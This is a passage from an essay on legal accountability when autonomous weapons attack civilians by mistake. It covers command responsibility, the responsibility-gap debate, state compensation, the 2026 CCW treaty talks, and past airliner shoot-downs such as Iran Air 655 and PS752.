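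Spadaro also argues that command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and that a machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot have the required mental element. She replies to the example of the impaired soldier that such excuses are exceptional, whereas machines always lack a guilty mind. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, agrees that present law requires a subordinate who can form criminal intent.

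This is the strongest objection, and it is even stronger for unintended engagements. Suppose a court accepted that State A's drone could "know" things as a soldier does. The drone classified the bus as a radar vehicle, so it did not "know" it was attacking civilians. A human pilot who made the same honest mistake would not have committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so treating the drone as a soldier leads to an acquittal. Mental impairment is a poor comparison because it excuses a person who has done something criminal, while an honest mistake of fact means a necessary element of the crime is missing.

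Buchan and Tsagourias can avoid this result only by holding that the prohibited act is enough. Applied consistently, that rule would also make commanders guilty of war crimes for failing to prevent the honest mistakes of human pilots. Some people might welcome this, given how often the same errors recur in air campaigns, but it would be a major change to criminal law and would have little to do with machines. The rule would fit better if command responsibility were a separate offence of neglecting a duty, as Buchan and Tsagourias think it should be. Coco also considers that possibility but says it could require significant legal development.

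Spadaro's remaining objection is that nobody can punish a machine. The commander could not discipline it or refer it to a prosecutor, so she concludes that the commander lacks effective control. This is the least convincing of her arguments. The judges in *Bemba* defined effective control as the ability to prevent or repress crimes or to submit them to the authorities, and a commander who can switch off a drone can prevent its attacks. They also read "repress" broadly to include restraining and holding back. Grounding a faulty fleet stops repeated attacks more reliably than punishing one soldier. Even so, the objection that there is no underlying crime defeats the proposal under present law.

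Scharf and Bazzy also propose convicting people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator", which raises a similar problem. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 of contributing to a massacre. Katanga had helped a group of people who intended to commit crimes. Coco points out that an accessory must assist a crime, and that the provision used against Katanga refers to a "group of persons".

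### The human subordinate who launches a faulty system

Command responsibility needs no extension if the subordinate is a person. For example, if a captain commits a war crime by having a crew launch drones known to attack civilians, and the captain's colonel knew or should have known and did nothing, the colonel can be guilty under Article 28 as it stands.

Spadaro explains that the operator probably did not expect a system's first malfunction, and so committed no crime for which a superior could be responsible. But the malfunction puts both on notice. A superior who lets subordinates keep using the system may be responsible for later attacks, and may have to withdraw it until engineers have corrected the fault. Spadaro derives other duties from existing case law. Superiors should have crews trained in how the system works, how it can fail and how to deactivate it. They should also obtain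 reports on its attacks and limit where and when crews use it.

Coco describes a harder example, in which a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite reports of earlier cases of mistaken identity, and the weapon destroys a school. Coco doubts that the general is responsible as the weapon's superior, since the weapon is not a person. If the general ordered the deployment, a prosecutor would do better to charge the general directly with the attack. Command responsibility is more useful against higher-ranking commanders who received the same reports and allowed the deployment to continue.

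Command responsibility is hard to use here because the superior's guilt depends on the operator's. A superior can be convicted for what they "should have known", but only if the operator acted with the mental element of the war crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires the operator to have been close to certain that the harm would occur. An operator who knows that the drones occasionally hit the wrong target is not close to certain that the next one will. A court that accepted recklessness could convict in more of these cases.

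Programmers can also be subordinates if they work within the chain of command. Here too, a prosecutor must show that the programmer committed a war crime before a superior can be held responsible.

### Discipline without a war crime

Armies can reprimand officers, remove them from command, end their careers or try them for military offences even when no war crime has been committed. Spadaro notes that the American lawyer James Kraska prefers the term "command accountability", which covers these measures as well as criminal trials. On this view, commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors for every weapon they use, including one that chooses its own targets. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked".

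A military can discipline senior commanders without proving anyone's intent. In 2017 two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. The US Navy dismissed the vice-admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, who was not on either ship, because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. American military law also makes neglect of duty an offence, whether or not a subordinate has committed a crime. An officer who ignored a safety report about a drone could be guilty of this offence even if nobody intended the attack that followed.

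A drawback of military discipline is that the army judges its own officers, often in private, and may care more about the failed mission than about the victims. Discipline can also discourage honesty. If the first officer to report a misfire is removed from command, the next may describe a misfire as a lawful strike, and the army will lose the warning it needs to correct the software. An army could reduce this problem by punishing officers who hide misfires or fail to act on them, and by being lenient with those who report them promptly.

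### The bus, before and after the first report

Suppose the commander in State A supervises several crews, and the drone that destroyed the bus was the first to misfire. The commander then receives a report that a drone crossed the border and attacked a civilian vehicle, for reasons nobody yet understands. The table shows how each element applies to the first launch and to a launch made after the report, which ends in a second attack on a bus.

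| Element | First launch | Launch after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinates under effective control | The launch crew; also the drone, for Buchan and Tsagourias | The same |
| Knowledge | Nothing suggested that a drone would leave its area or attack a bus | The commander knows that one drone did both, and that the others run the same software |
| Measures | The drones passed their tests, and the commander set a perimeter and followed procedure | The commander should at least limit or stop launches, order an investigation and warn the crews |
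| Crime by a subordinate | None, since the crew expected to hit radar vehicles | For Spadaro, only if the crew had the mental element; for Buchan and Tsagourias, the attack itself is enough |
| Causation | No neglect by the commander led to the attack | Grounding the drones would have prevented the attack |

The commander is probably innocent of the first attack, even if the drone counts as a subordinate, because the knowledge element is missing. A prosecutor's best argument would be that a competent officer would have asked what the drone does when it loses track of its position.

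After the report, the commander's liability depends on how the commander responds. Suppose the commander grounds the drones, engineers find and correct a fault, and the drones pass new tests. If one later hits another bus for an unrelated reason, the commander is protected under *Bemba*, since a reasonable measure is not inadequate merely because it failed.

The commander may have a good reason to keep the drones flying, because State C's radars guide missiles that kill State A's pilots, and grounding the drones would leave those radars working. *Bemba* allows the commander to take this into account and choose a lesser measure, such as moving the perimeter 50 kilometres back from the border, but it does not excuse a commander who weighs the risks and then changes nothing.

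If the commander passes on the report and lets the crews carry on, the crews' guilt depends on what the investigation found. If engineers have shown that the software classifies every bus with a rooftop air-conditioning unit as a radar vehicle, and a regular bus service crosses the area, a crew that launches anyway can be almost certain of killing civilians, and the commander is responsible for failing to stop it. If the report describes one unexplained error in a thousand flights, the crew has no such certainty, and neither the crew nor the commander is liable.

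Now suppose the commander hides the report. The crews launch the drones in good faith and commit no crime, so on Spadaro's reading the commander cannot be held responsible as a superior. A commander who keeps the crews ignorant is then safer from this charge than one who informs them. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly with using innocent crews to commit a crime, since the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person who is not guilty. But they would have to prove the commander's own intent or knowledge, and could no longer rely on "should have known". State A's military courts could punish the concealment as neglect of duty without proving a war crime.

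## The view that present law leaves a gap, and what its holders would add

When the first drone destroyed the bus, State A's commander had no reason to expect it to leave its area, the crew believed they were hunting radar vehicles, and the engineers had tested the software. State A may still owe State B compensation, but no court could convict any of these people. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners conclude that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, meaning serious harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Some of them want to ban such weapons, while others would make states pay whether or not anyone was at fault, or would punish officers who take reckless risks.

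### From learning machines to killer robots

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*, which discussed learning machines in general, including a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. People normally hold an operator or manufacturer responsible for a machine because that person knows how it will behave and could have chosen otherwise. Both conditions weaken when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The programmer did not write the rule that led to the harm, and the operator cannot read it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which no one can be held responsible in the traditional sense.

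An army can avoid part of this problem by freezing a weapon's software before launch, but frozen software can still be unpredictable. State A's drone was trained to recognize radar vehicles long before the war, yet its commander could not have predicted how it would respond to a bus unlike any in its training images.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the premise that an army may kill only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. His example is an aircraft with advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

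Sparrow considers whom to blame when an autonomous aircraft attacks the wrong people, and rejects every candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that this would sometimes happen, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft makes its own choices, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander's order did not determine who would die. Officers who fire inaccurate artillery are responsible for where the shells land, but Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to hold a commander responsible in the same way as a weapon makes more of the choices itself. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

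Sparrow's argument fits the aircraft he imagines much better than a loitering munition. State A's drone had no reasons of its own. It compared sensor data with a target profile, and people had chosen the profile, the area and the time, so the artillery comparison is still fairly close. Sparrow's premise is also disputable. Armies already kill people in accidents for which nobody is to blame, and few ethicists conclude from this that all use of force is wrong.

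Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic turned the philosophical argument into a legal one in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They argued that operators would be guilty only if they deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime, and that command responsibility does not fit machines. They also examined civil suits, which do not require criminal intent, but American law protects the government and its military contractors from most suits over harm in combat, and a family in a war zone can rarely afford to prove a defect in a foreign company's software. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them.

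### Why intent fails for an unforeseen strike

The legal version of the gap depends mostly on a few words in the Rome Statute. The war crime that best fits the bus is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. Under Article 30, which sets the general mental element for the Statute's crimes, a person must act with intent and knowledge. This breaks down as follows:

- *Conduct.* The person means to do the act.
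- *Consequences.* The person means to cause the result, or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".
- *Circumstances.* The person is aware that a relevant fact exists, such as that the people under attack are civilians.

State A's commander meant to launch the drones, but believed they would attack radar vehicles and did not intend to attack a bus or know that one would be attacked. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the mental element, and the Statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who never bothered to read the test reports could therefore also lack intent, which makes the gap wider than the bus case suggests.

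Judges at the International Criminal Court have read these words narrowly. In an early decision in its first case, the court accepted that a person could be guilty if they knew of a substantial risk and took it anyway. Later judges rejected this, and in 2014 the Appeals Chamber required virtual certainty that the result would follow. Bo cites a 2008 decision that requires direct intent for the crime of attacking civilians, meaning that the person must aim to attack civilians.

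Other crimes in the Statute do not help much. Launching an attack that causes excessive civilian harm is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. The Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, which would be a natural charge against someone who launches a weapon that cannot distinguish buses from military vehicles.

A recklessness standard would cover people who knowingly took a serious risk without good reason. The table compares how this standard and the Statute would treat an officer who launches a drone that then destroys a bus.

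| What the officer knew or wanted | Rome Statute | If recklessness were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit buses | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wanted to hit radar vehicles, but was practically certain that the drone would hit a bus | Probably guilty, unless judges insist on direct intent | Guilty |
| Knew that drones had attacked several buses for unknown reasons, and had no pressing need to launch | Not guilty | Guilty |
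| Carelessly failed to read a report of those attacks | Not guilty | Not guilty, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk |
| Had no warning | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Gaeta points out that repeated misfires can establish intent. An officer who launches the same weapon after it has repeatedly struck civilians can hardly claim not to know what it will do. The number of misfires needed depends on what the officer compares them with. Suppose drones have attacked buses on three of 3,000 flights. An officer who looks only at flights will expect about one wrong attack per 1,000, which is far from certainty. But if those were the only three flights on which a drone had a bus in view, the drones attacked every time, and the risk on a road with a regular bus service is very high.

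If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of another misfire after *k* misfires in *n* similar encounters is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is about 67 per cent after one misfire in one encounter, 80 per cent after three in three, and about 95 per cent after 20 in 20. Recklessness is therefore plausible after the first bus if the officer knows that the drones will meet another. A court that insisted on virtual certainty might have to wait for many more deaths, unless engineers found the cause first. Gaeta's point is strongest when somebody has worked out why the misfires happen.

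A prosecutor might also try to prove certainty across a whole campaign, since a general who approves 5,000 attacks with a 1 per cent error rate is practically certain that some will kill civilians. But by this reasoning almost any general who approves a long bombing campaign would be a war criminal, however carefully the pilots choose their targets. Courts are more likely to ask what the accused knew about a particular attack, and for any one of the 5,000 the general expected a lawful target.

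### Human errors also go unpunished

Kevin Jon Heller, in the 2023 article that Bo answers, accepts that nobody may be guilty when an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, but argues that this is nothing new. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, its operator commits no crime unless they suspected the fault. A soldier who attacks a car believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime either. Heller concludes that a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets, so the gap might even shrink.

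This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machines brought unpunished killing into war. Bo accepts that the gap already exists, and says it extends beyond the crimes Heller discusses, but objects to treating it as inevitable. War crimes law concentrates on intended harm, governments have had little will to pursue unintended harm, and many people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable, but all of these could change.

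Bo also argues that autonomous systems make the existing gap harder to close, because control is spread over many people and long periods. It may be unclear who counts in criminal law as having launched an attack, or whether a programmer's choice caused it. Bo expects that prosecutors will increasingly have to charge people with failing to supervise or stop a system, and that guilt will depend on which risks the accused could foresee and understand.

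Studies of aviation that Bo cites found that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying, so the nearest human was blamed when supposedly foolproof equipment failed. Some cases involving self-driving vehicles have followed the same pattern. Courts could treat drone crews this way too, which would formally close the gap by punishing people with little control over the outcome. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous or AI-enabled targeting system, so these comparisons are only a guide.

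Heller's comparison is also weak because it sets machine errors beside honest human mistakes, and some human mistakes are careless. A pilot who fires on a car without looking properly may escape a war crimes charge and still face a court martial. If a drone makes the same attack, there is no pilot to discipline, and any carelessness lies with people who worked on the drone earlier. Replacing the pilot therefore leaves the gap much the same for honest errors but widens it for careless ones, unless the military also investigates its programmers, testers and buyers.

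### A gap by choice

Filler, writing for a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, denies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the technology creates any gap, and attributes any lack of accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". A rifle does not intend to kill, and the person who authorises its use is responsible. Likewise, a commander who sets the targets and limits for an autonomous system delegates the execution of an attack but not the responsibility for it.

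On this view, the danger is that officers will use machines to feel less responsible. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". As confidence scores, certificates and approvals accumulate between a leader and a killing, the leader comes to feel that the system authorised it. Holders of this view would insist on responsibility when the commander plans the operation. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, it is wrong to use it there, and the officers who approve its use are to blame.

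Filler relies on naval practice, in which a captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another still answers for the collision because responsibility comes with command. But the captain is usually removed from command rather than imprisoned, and Filler adds that leaders are not punished for every failure. The example shows that a military can always decide in advance who must answer for a machine, but not that this person did anything blameworthy, which is the question that concerns Sparrow and the criminal courts.

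Filler's answer therefore works well for a commander who hides a misfire report, or an army that fields a weapon it does not understand. It is weaker for the first attack on the bus, when State A had tested the drones and set a perimeter. State A could still name the commander as the person who answers for the attack, but dismissing a blameless officer would do nothing for the passengers' families.

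Filler also raises a difficulty for those who want a ban. A commander may choose a human method that is more predictable, but slower or less discriminating, over a precise, tightly constrained but less proven AI system. The commander then accepts civilian deaths that the system might have prevented. This difficulty is real only if the system is better in practice, which is hard to establish because figures on human error are missing.

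### Paying without fault

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes to separate compensation from blame, as domestic law has long done. A factory owner may go to prison for poisoning a river deliberately, but may only have to pay for doing it by accident. In an article on autonomous weapons in 2016, and more generally in *War Torts* (2022), Crootof argued that international law has developed criminal liability but neglected compensation. Her "war torts" regime would keep prosecutions for war crimes, but would also make states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict, even from lawful attacks, and give individual victims a way to claim.

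Unlike the view that a state breaks the law whenever its weapon hits civilians, this regime would make State A pay even if it had done nothing unlawful. A government might find that easier to accept, because paying would not mean admitting a breach. The regime would also cover civilians who die near a genuine radar vehicle in a lawful attack. They would have no claim even under a strict ban on attacking civilians.

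The Israeli lawyer Yaël Ronen explored a similar duty in a 2009 article on incidental injury to civilians. The case for it rests on fairness, because the army gains the military advantage from a lawful attack while civilians who had no say in it suffer some of the harm.

Liability would also change what careful states do. If State A must pay 10 million dollars for each wrong attack, and 50 of its 5,000 drones strike civilians, it would owe 500 million dollars, or 100,000 dollars per launch. State A would then have a reason to launch only when the target is worth the added expense. Extra testing that halved the errors would save 250 million dollars, so State A would also have a reason to buy it for any amount less than that.

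International law already has a liability model for machines that cause unintended damage. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state that launches an object is absolutely liable for the damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's state does not have to prove negligence. If one satellite damages another in space, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. A state can escape absolute liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

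Canada invoked the convention after the Soviet Union lost control of Cosmos 954, a reconnaissance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. The satellite broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a large, thinly populated area. Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million of that under the convention and general principles of law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

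The case resembles the attack on the bus in some ways. A state's machine left its intended path and harmed a country uninvolved in its mission, without anyone wanting it to. Canada did not need to reconstruct what had failed aboard the satellite. But the two governments settled by negotiation, so no court decided whether clean-up costs counted as "damage" under the convention, and Canada recovered only about a fifth of what it spent.

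Such an agreement would be harder to reach for war. In 1972 only a few countries launched satellites, accidents were rare, and most governments could suffer damage from satellites but not cause it. In a war, both sides harm civilians, sometimes by the thousand, and the states with the most weapons would pay the most. Making attackers pay for every civilian death might also give an unscrupulous enemy another reason to put its forces among civilians. A narrower agreement, covering only harm to neutral countries, would avoid most of these problems. State B, like Canada, had no part in the operation that harmed it.

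Human Rights Watch objected in 2015 that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it condemns no one and does too little to deter. A rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. This is a fair objection to using liability as the only remedy, but Crootof would also keep prosecutions.

Scharf and Bazzy also reject strict liability, which the legal scholar Mia Swart and others have proposed for international crimes. They would rather adapt the existing rules on commanders and accomplices, partly by treating software as a "digital subordinate", so that prosecutors look for people who deserve blame. Their objection is persuasive for criminal trials, where strict liability could send a careful officer to prison, but it has little bearing on Crootof's regime, in which the state pays and no one is imprisoned.

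### A crime of reckless use

Some cases that lack the required intent still involve serious wrongdoing, which compensation would not address. A new crime could cover anyone who launches an autonomous system, or keeps it in use, while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will attack civilians. Lawmakers could limit the crime to cases where civilians die, or they could punish the dangerous launch itself, as many countries punish dangerous driving when nobody is hurt. The second option would require military prosecutors to second-guess many attacks that harmed no one.

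If a commander hides the report of the first misfire, prosecutors can hardly convict the commander as a superior, because the crews launch the drones innocently. The new crime would apply directly, because the commander knew of the risk, kept the drones flying and hid the danger from crews who might have refused to launch them.

The main objection is that every attack in war carries some risk to civilians, and the law allows much of it. Judges would need to know how much risk is too much, but states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons. A court could instead consider whether the officer used the weapon in conditions its testers had warned against, disabled a safeguard, or carried on after a misfire without asking why. Deeks's "abundance of caution" standard, which she proposed for states, would give courts a fuller list of precautions. Most of these questions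 concern the period before an attack, so they would also direct attention to senior officers, not only the last person at the controls.

Recklessness is a flawed standard because it requires awareness of the risk, so an officer who avoids reading incident reports is safer from conviction than one who reads them. Lawmakers could extend the crime to wilful blindness or gross negligence, but many criminal lawyers object to labelling someone a war criminal for not knowing something.

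A new crime in the Rome Statute would also have limited reach. An amendment to the list of war crimes needs the approval of two thirds of the member states, and it then applies only to those that accept it. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. National parliaments could act sooner by adding the offence to their military codes, though each army would then prosecute its own officers.

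No version of this crime would cover the first attack on the bus, since nobody was aware of the danger. The crime would shrink the gap to cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Convicting someone in those cases would be unjust, so compensation is the better remedy.

### A treaty

Those who see a gap in present law have put most of their effort into a treaty. Governments have negotiated in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari describes the adoption by consensus as a diplomatic breakthrough, but explains that the report's definition of these weapons leaves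 important questions open.

The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair said the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors and weapons the parts that work together can change from one attack to the next.

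The breadth of the definition affects responsibility. If a sensor on a ship finds a bus, software in a distant data centre classifies it and a drone destroys it, a wide definition brings the sensor, the software and the drone under whatever duties a treaty imposes. It might also oblige states to conduct legal reviews of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. But the reference to loss of life suggests that the definition would not cover an attack program that only wipes a hospital's records.

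The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has the fullest published wording on accountability. It contains the general statement on responsibility and the duty to investigate incidents. It would also require states to ensure individual accountability, in line with their existing obligations under the law of armed conflict, including by operating these weapons under a responsible chain of human command. States would have to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.

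In weaker language, states "should" also provide understandable interfaces and clear instructions and training, partly to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. The draft report the chair circulated in July 2026 added that weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep these provisions and the measures on accountability.

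Even if all of this became binding, it would close little of the gap. The December draft contains no duty to compensate victims and no crime of recklessness, and it ties individual accountability to existing obligations, under which a careful commander is innocent. Traceability would help investigators, but Filler rightly separates it from accountability, since a log can show how a system reached its output without showing who must answer for it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons, so the campaign sees the rules on control as the real remedy.

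Those rules lost some of their force during the talks. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but regretted two omissions. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the return of a rule limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. One of its examples is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The rule would stop an army from listing such buses as targets. But it would not have saved the bus in State B, because State A was already targeting only radar vehicles and the drone misclassified the bus.

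Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the expert group's adopted report incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a binding instrument. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

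The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states favoured binding rules at the conference's midpoint. The convention has 128 parties, and the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate such rules (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Türkiye had already rejected the expert group's text as a basis for binding law. Its delegate also denied, in a United Nations transcript, that the references to human control and judgement create any new legal standard.

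The CCW works by consensus, so a few states could hold out against the majority. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the wording weakened over the conference's last night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether it will be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward.

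Both judgements have some support. For the first time, all the parties have a mandate to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one of them can block a binding text. Earlier in the week, delegates had also discussed an instrument that would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary. This would suit governments that see no gap, but it would do little for those who think existing law is the problem, because a clearer statement of the rule on intent would still leave nobody guilty of the first attack on the bus.

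Løvold concludes that supporters of strong rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when, frustrated with the convention's weak rules on landmines, they completed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include compensation and a crime of reckless use, since its supporters would not need the consent of the military powers. But it would bind only the states that joined, so State B could not rely on it against State A if State A had not joined.

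## How states have treated accidental attacks

Customary international law comes from what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. If governments paid for accidental attacks because they believed they were legally obliged to, their conduct would support the strict reading, under which an honest mistake is still a breach. If they refused to pay whenever the mistake was reasonable, and other governments accepted the refusal, that would support the view that a state is responsible only for careless mistakes. Accidental attacks in the past few decades provide some evidence for each view. They are an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons, because in most of them a person decided to fire, and in the others the automation was simple.

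### Airliners taken for attackers

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Navy investigators later found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members were telling the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The captain took it for a hostile fighter and authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Aegis has a mode in which it can fire by itself, but in this case people decided to fire.

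President Ronald Reagan expressed regret and called the shooting a proper defensive action. Nobody faced a court martial, and the navy later decorated the captain for his time in command. The United Kingdom, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil were among the governments that seemed to accept the American argument about mistaken self-defence.

The president also offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without being obliged to. The State Department's legal adviser asked where the money could come from, and the Justice Department answered in *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989). The Pentagon's rules for settling claims did not cover combat, but the government could draw on the fund that pays court judgments, because Iran had already sued at the International Court of Justice and other countries whose citizens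 had died were likely to sue too. The government could therefore announce the payments as a humanitarian gesture while accounting for them as the settlement of a lawsuit.

In February 1996, Iran and the United States settled their case over the downing of an Iranian jet, before the International Court of Justice had ruled. Under the *Settlement Agreement* lodged with the Court, the United States paid 131.8 million dollars, of which 61.8 million went to the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, or about 249,000 dollars per victim. The other 70 million settled unrelated claims, as the records of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) show. The agreement repeats the American expression of "deep regret", contains no admission of a breach, and provides that it "shall not constitute a legal precedent". The State Department stressed that no American money would go to Iran's government, according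 to Briscoe's Associated Press report, *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*.

*Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022), a university thesis, lists shoot-downs that include an El Al airliner over Bulgaria in 1955 and a Libyan airliner that Israeli fighters attacked over the Sinai in 1973. Bulgaria and Israel each eventually paid money for the victims without conceding that they were legally obliged to.

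The written law on airliners has become stricter since then. After a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner in 1983, governments added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, with no exception for mistakes. But it preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, so a state can still argue that it honestly believed it was defending itself. The article came into force in 1998, too late to apply to the *Vincennes* case.

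The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is the best-documented test of the newer rule. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American forces used, and moved air-defence vehicles into place around Tehran in case the United States struck back. It put one of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1, beneath a normal departure route from the city's international airport, which stayed open. The airliner took off at 06:12. The Tor-M1 fired at it about two minutes later and again half a minute after that, killing all 176 people on board.

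The Tor missile system can track targets automatically, but according to Iran, the operator mistook the Boeing airliner for a cruise missile and fired without the required authorisation. Iranian accident investigators also reported that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction than it was.

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the Ukrainian jet, then admitted it and blamed human error. In the *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023) at the International Court of Justice, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom allege that Iran bulldozed the crash site before it admitted the strike. Iran's military prosecutor wrote of "carelessness and recklessness" by the personnel involved. A military court convicted ten people without publishing their names, and reportedly sentenced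 the missile vehicle's commander to 13 years in prison. The families' association rejected the trial, and relatives complained that it had reached only low-ranking officers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Canada-led Group Denounces ‘Sham Trials’ of Iranian Troops in Ukraine Jet Downing*.

Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. It has never accepted that it broke international law, and it told the four governments that its handling of the case, including compensation, was "based on and even beyond" its international obligations.

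Two sets of proceedings are under way, and they depend on different rules. The 2023 case at the International Court of Justice rests on the 1971 Montreal Convention, which deals with people who destroy aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", so human error is a natural defence for Iran. The four governments have therefore concentrated on what Iran failed to do before and after the attack, and most of their complaints are about a lack of care. Iran did not close the airspace or warn airlines, and in their view it did not hold an honest investigation.

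Iran filed objections to the Court's jurisdiction in January 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. Those proceedings were still suspended in August 2026, according to *The Case Timeline* on the families' website, PS752 Justice.

The other dispute went to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and concerns the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. The four governments do not have to prove intent in this case. The Council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. Iran's formal grounds of appeal are procedural: that the Council lacks jurisdiction, that Britain has no standing, and that the Council voted improperly on Iran's objections, according to the International Court of Justice (2025). Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash* reports that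 Iran also maintains before the Court that its forces fired "inadvertently and due to human error". The four governments filed their reply on 27 March 2026, Interfax-Ukraine reported. If the Council reaches the merits, it may have to decide whether a state can breach the ban on attacking airliners by mistake.

The most recent case ended much sooner, through an agreement between governments. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences near Grozny damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet, which crashed in Kazakhstan after trying to divert. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. Within days, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but he did not say who had caused it. At a meeting in October 2025, he told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that the causes were a Ukrainian drone in the area and "technical malfunctions" in the air-defence system, and that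 two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, according to the Kremlin's transcript (2025).

The weapon was a Pantsir-S1, which has automatic modes. Russia has not published which mode its crew was using, or what malfunctioned. In 2025 the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published a statement, attributed to a Russian air-defence captain, saying he had been ordered by telephone to fire. If that is true, "malfunction" is a poor description of what happened.

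On 15 April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. It reports an agreement on compensation but does not give an amount or mention a breach of law.

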